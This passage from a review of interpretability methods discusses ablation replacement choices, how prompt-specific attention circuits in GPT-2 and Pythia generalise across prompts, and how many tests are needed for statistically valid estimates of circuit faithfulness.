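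*FlyHack* (2026), a study of a vision model built on a map of a brain's connections, likewise treats replacing a value with zero, with an average, and with a value from a contrasting input as separate causal questions. Its estimates of which connections matter generally matched the measured effects better when they were calculated for the same kind of replacement that the experiment used.

Yan and colleagues repeated one of their comparisons on an MLP matrix, using zero instead of the mean and the same selected units, and their method kept its advantage. They did not run a similar check for attention, where they removed unit 266 entirely. If that unit is active on most tokens, replacing it with its average might leave much of the pattern intact.

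Bushnaq and colleagues say that because they work on weights, they don't have to choose a replacement activation. Their masks cover a range of strengths, which is better than relying on one value, but the range only runs from zero to the part's normal contribution.

### From one prompt to many

Even a perfect experiment on one prompt shows only how the model handles that prompt. Kamath and colleagues name heads after what they do in the example being studied and don't expect them to do only that elsewhere. They did find the concordance and discordance heads active on a second kind of question. When they asked the model whether 18+5=23, the concordance heads attended more strongly from "23" to "5", and when they replaced the "5" with "6", the discordance heads attended more strongly to the "6".

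In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) explain individual attention weights by intervention. They split the output of earlier parts of the model at the reading token into small pieces, then remove the most influential ones until the head's attention to a chosen source token falls below a threshold. They do the same at the source token. After each removal, they recompute the weights for all source tokens, so terms that cancel in the softmax have no effect.

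In sentences where the model has to name the person who receives something, the circuits depended strongly on the order of the two names in GPT-2 and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. Across languages, the model reused many of the same heads, but the information that drove their attention was often specific to the language. A decomposition could therefore respond correctly to every edit of one sentence but fail when the two names are swapped.

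The remedy is to sample many prompts and edits and report the uncertainty of the average. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends treating circuits as estimates and examines how they vary when researchers resample the data, paraphrase the prompts or choose a different contrasting input.

Asiaee supplies error bars for response agreement measured as $F$. If researchers fix the number of tests $n$ in advance and draw the prompts and edits independently, then with 95% confidence the measured value is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one when

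$$n \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A margin of 0.05 requires 738 tests, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 18,400. The bound assumes the worst case. In his experiments, methods that use the observed variation needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests. The bound doesn't hold if researchers keep checking and stop when the result looks good, so he also gives wider intervals that remain valid under repeated checking.

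These intervals are for the average, which rare failures barely affect. Researchers can look for such failures by testing more edits like those that have already gone wrong, as long as they correct for the extra tests when computing the average. If they test one kind of edit ten times as often as originally planned, each of those tests should count a tenth as much.
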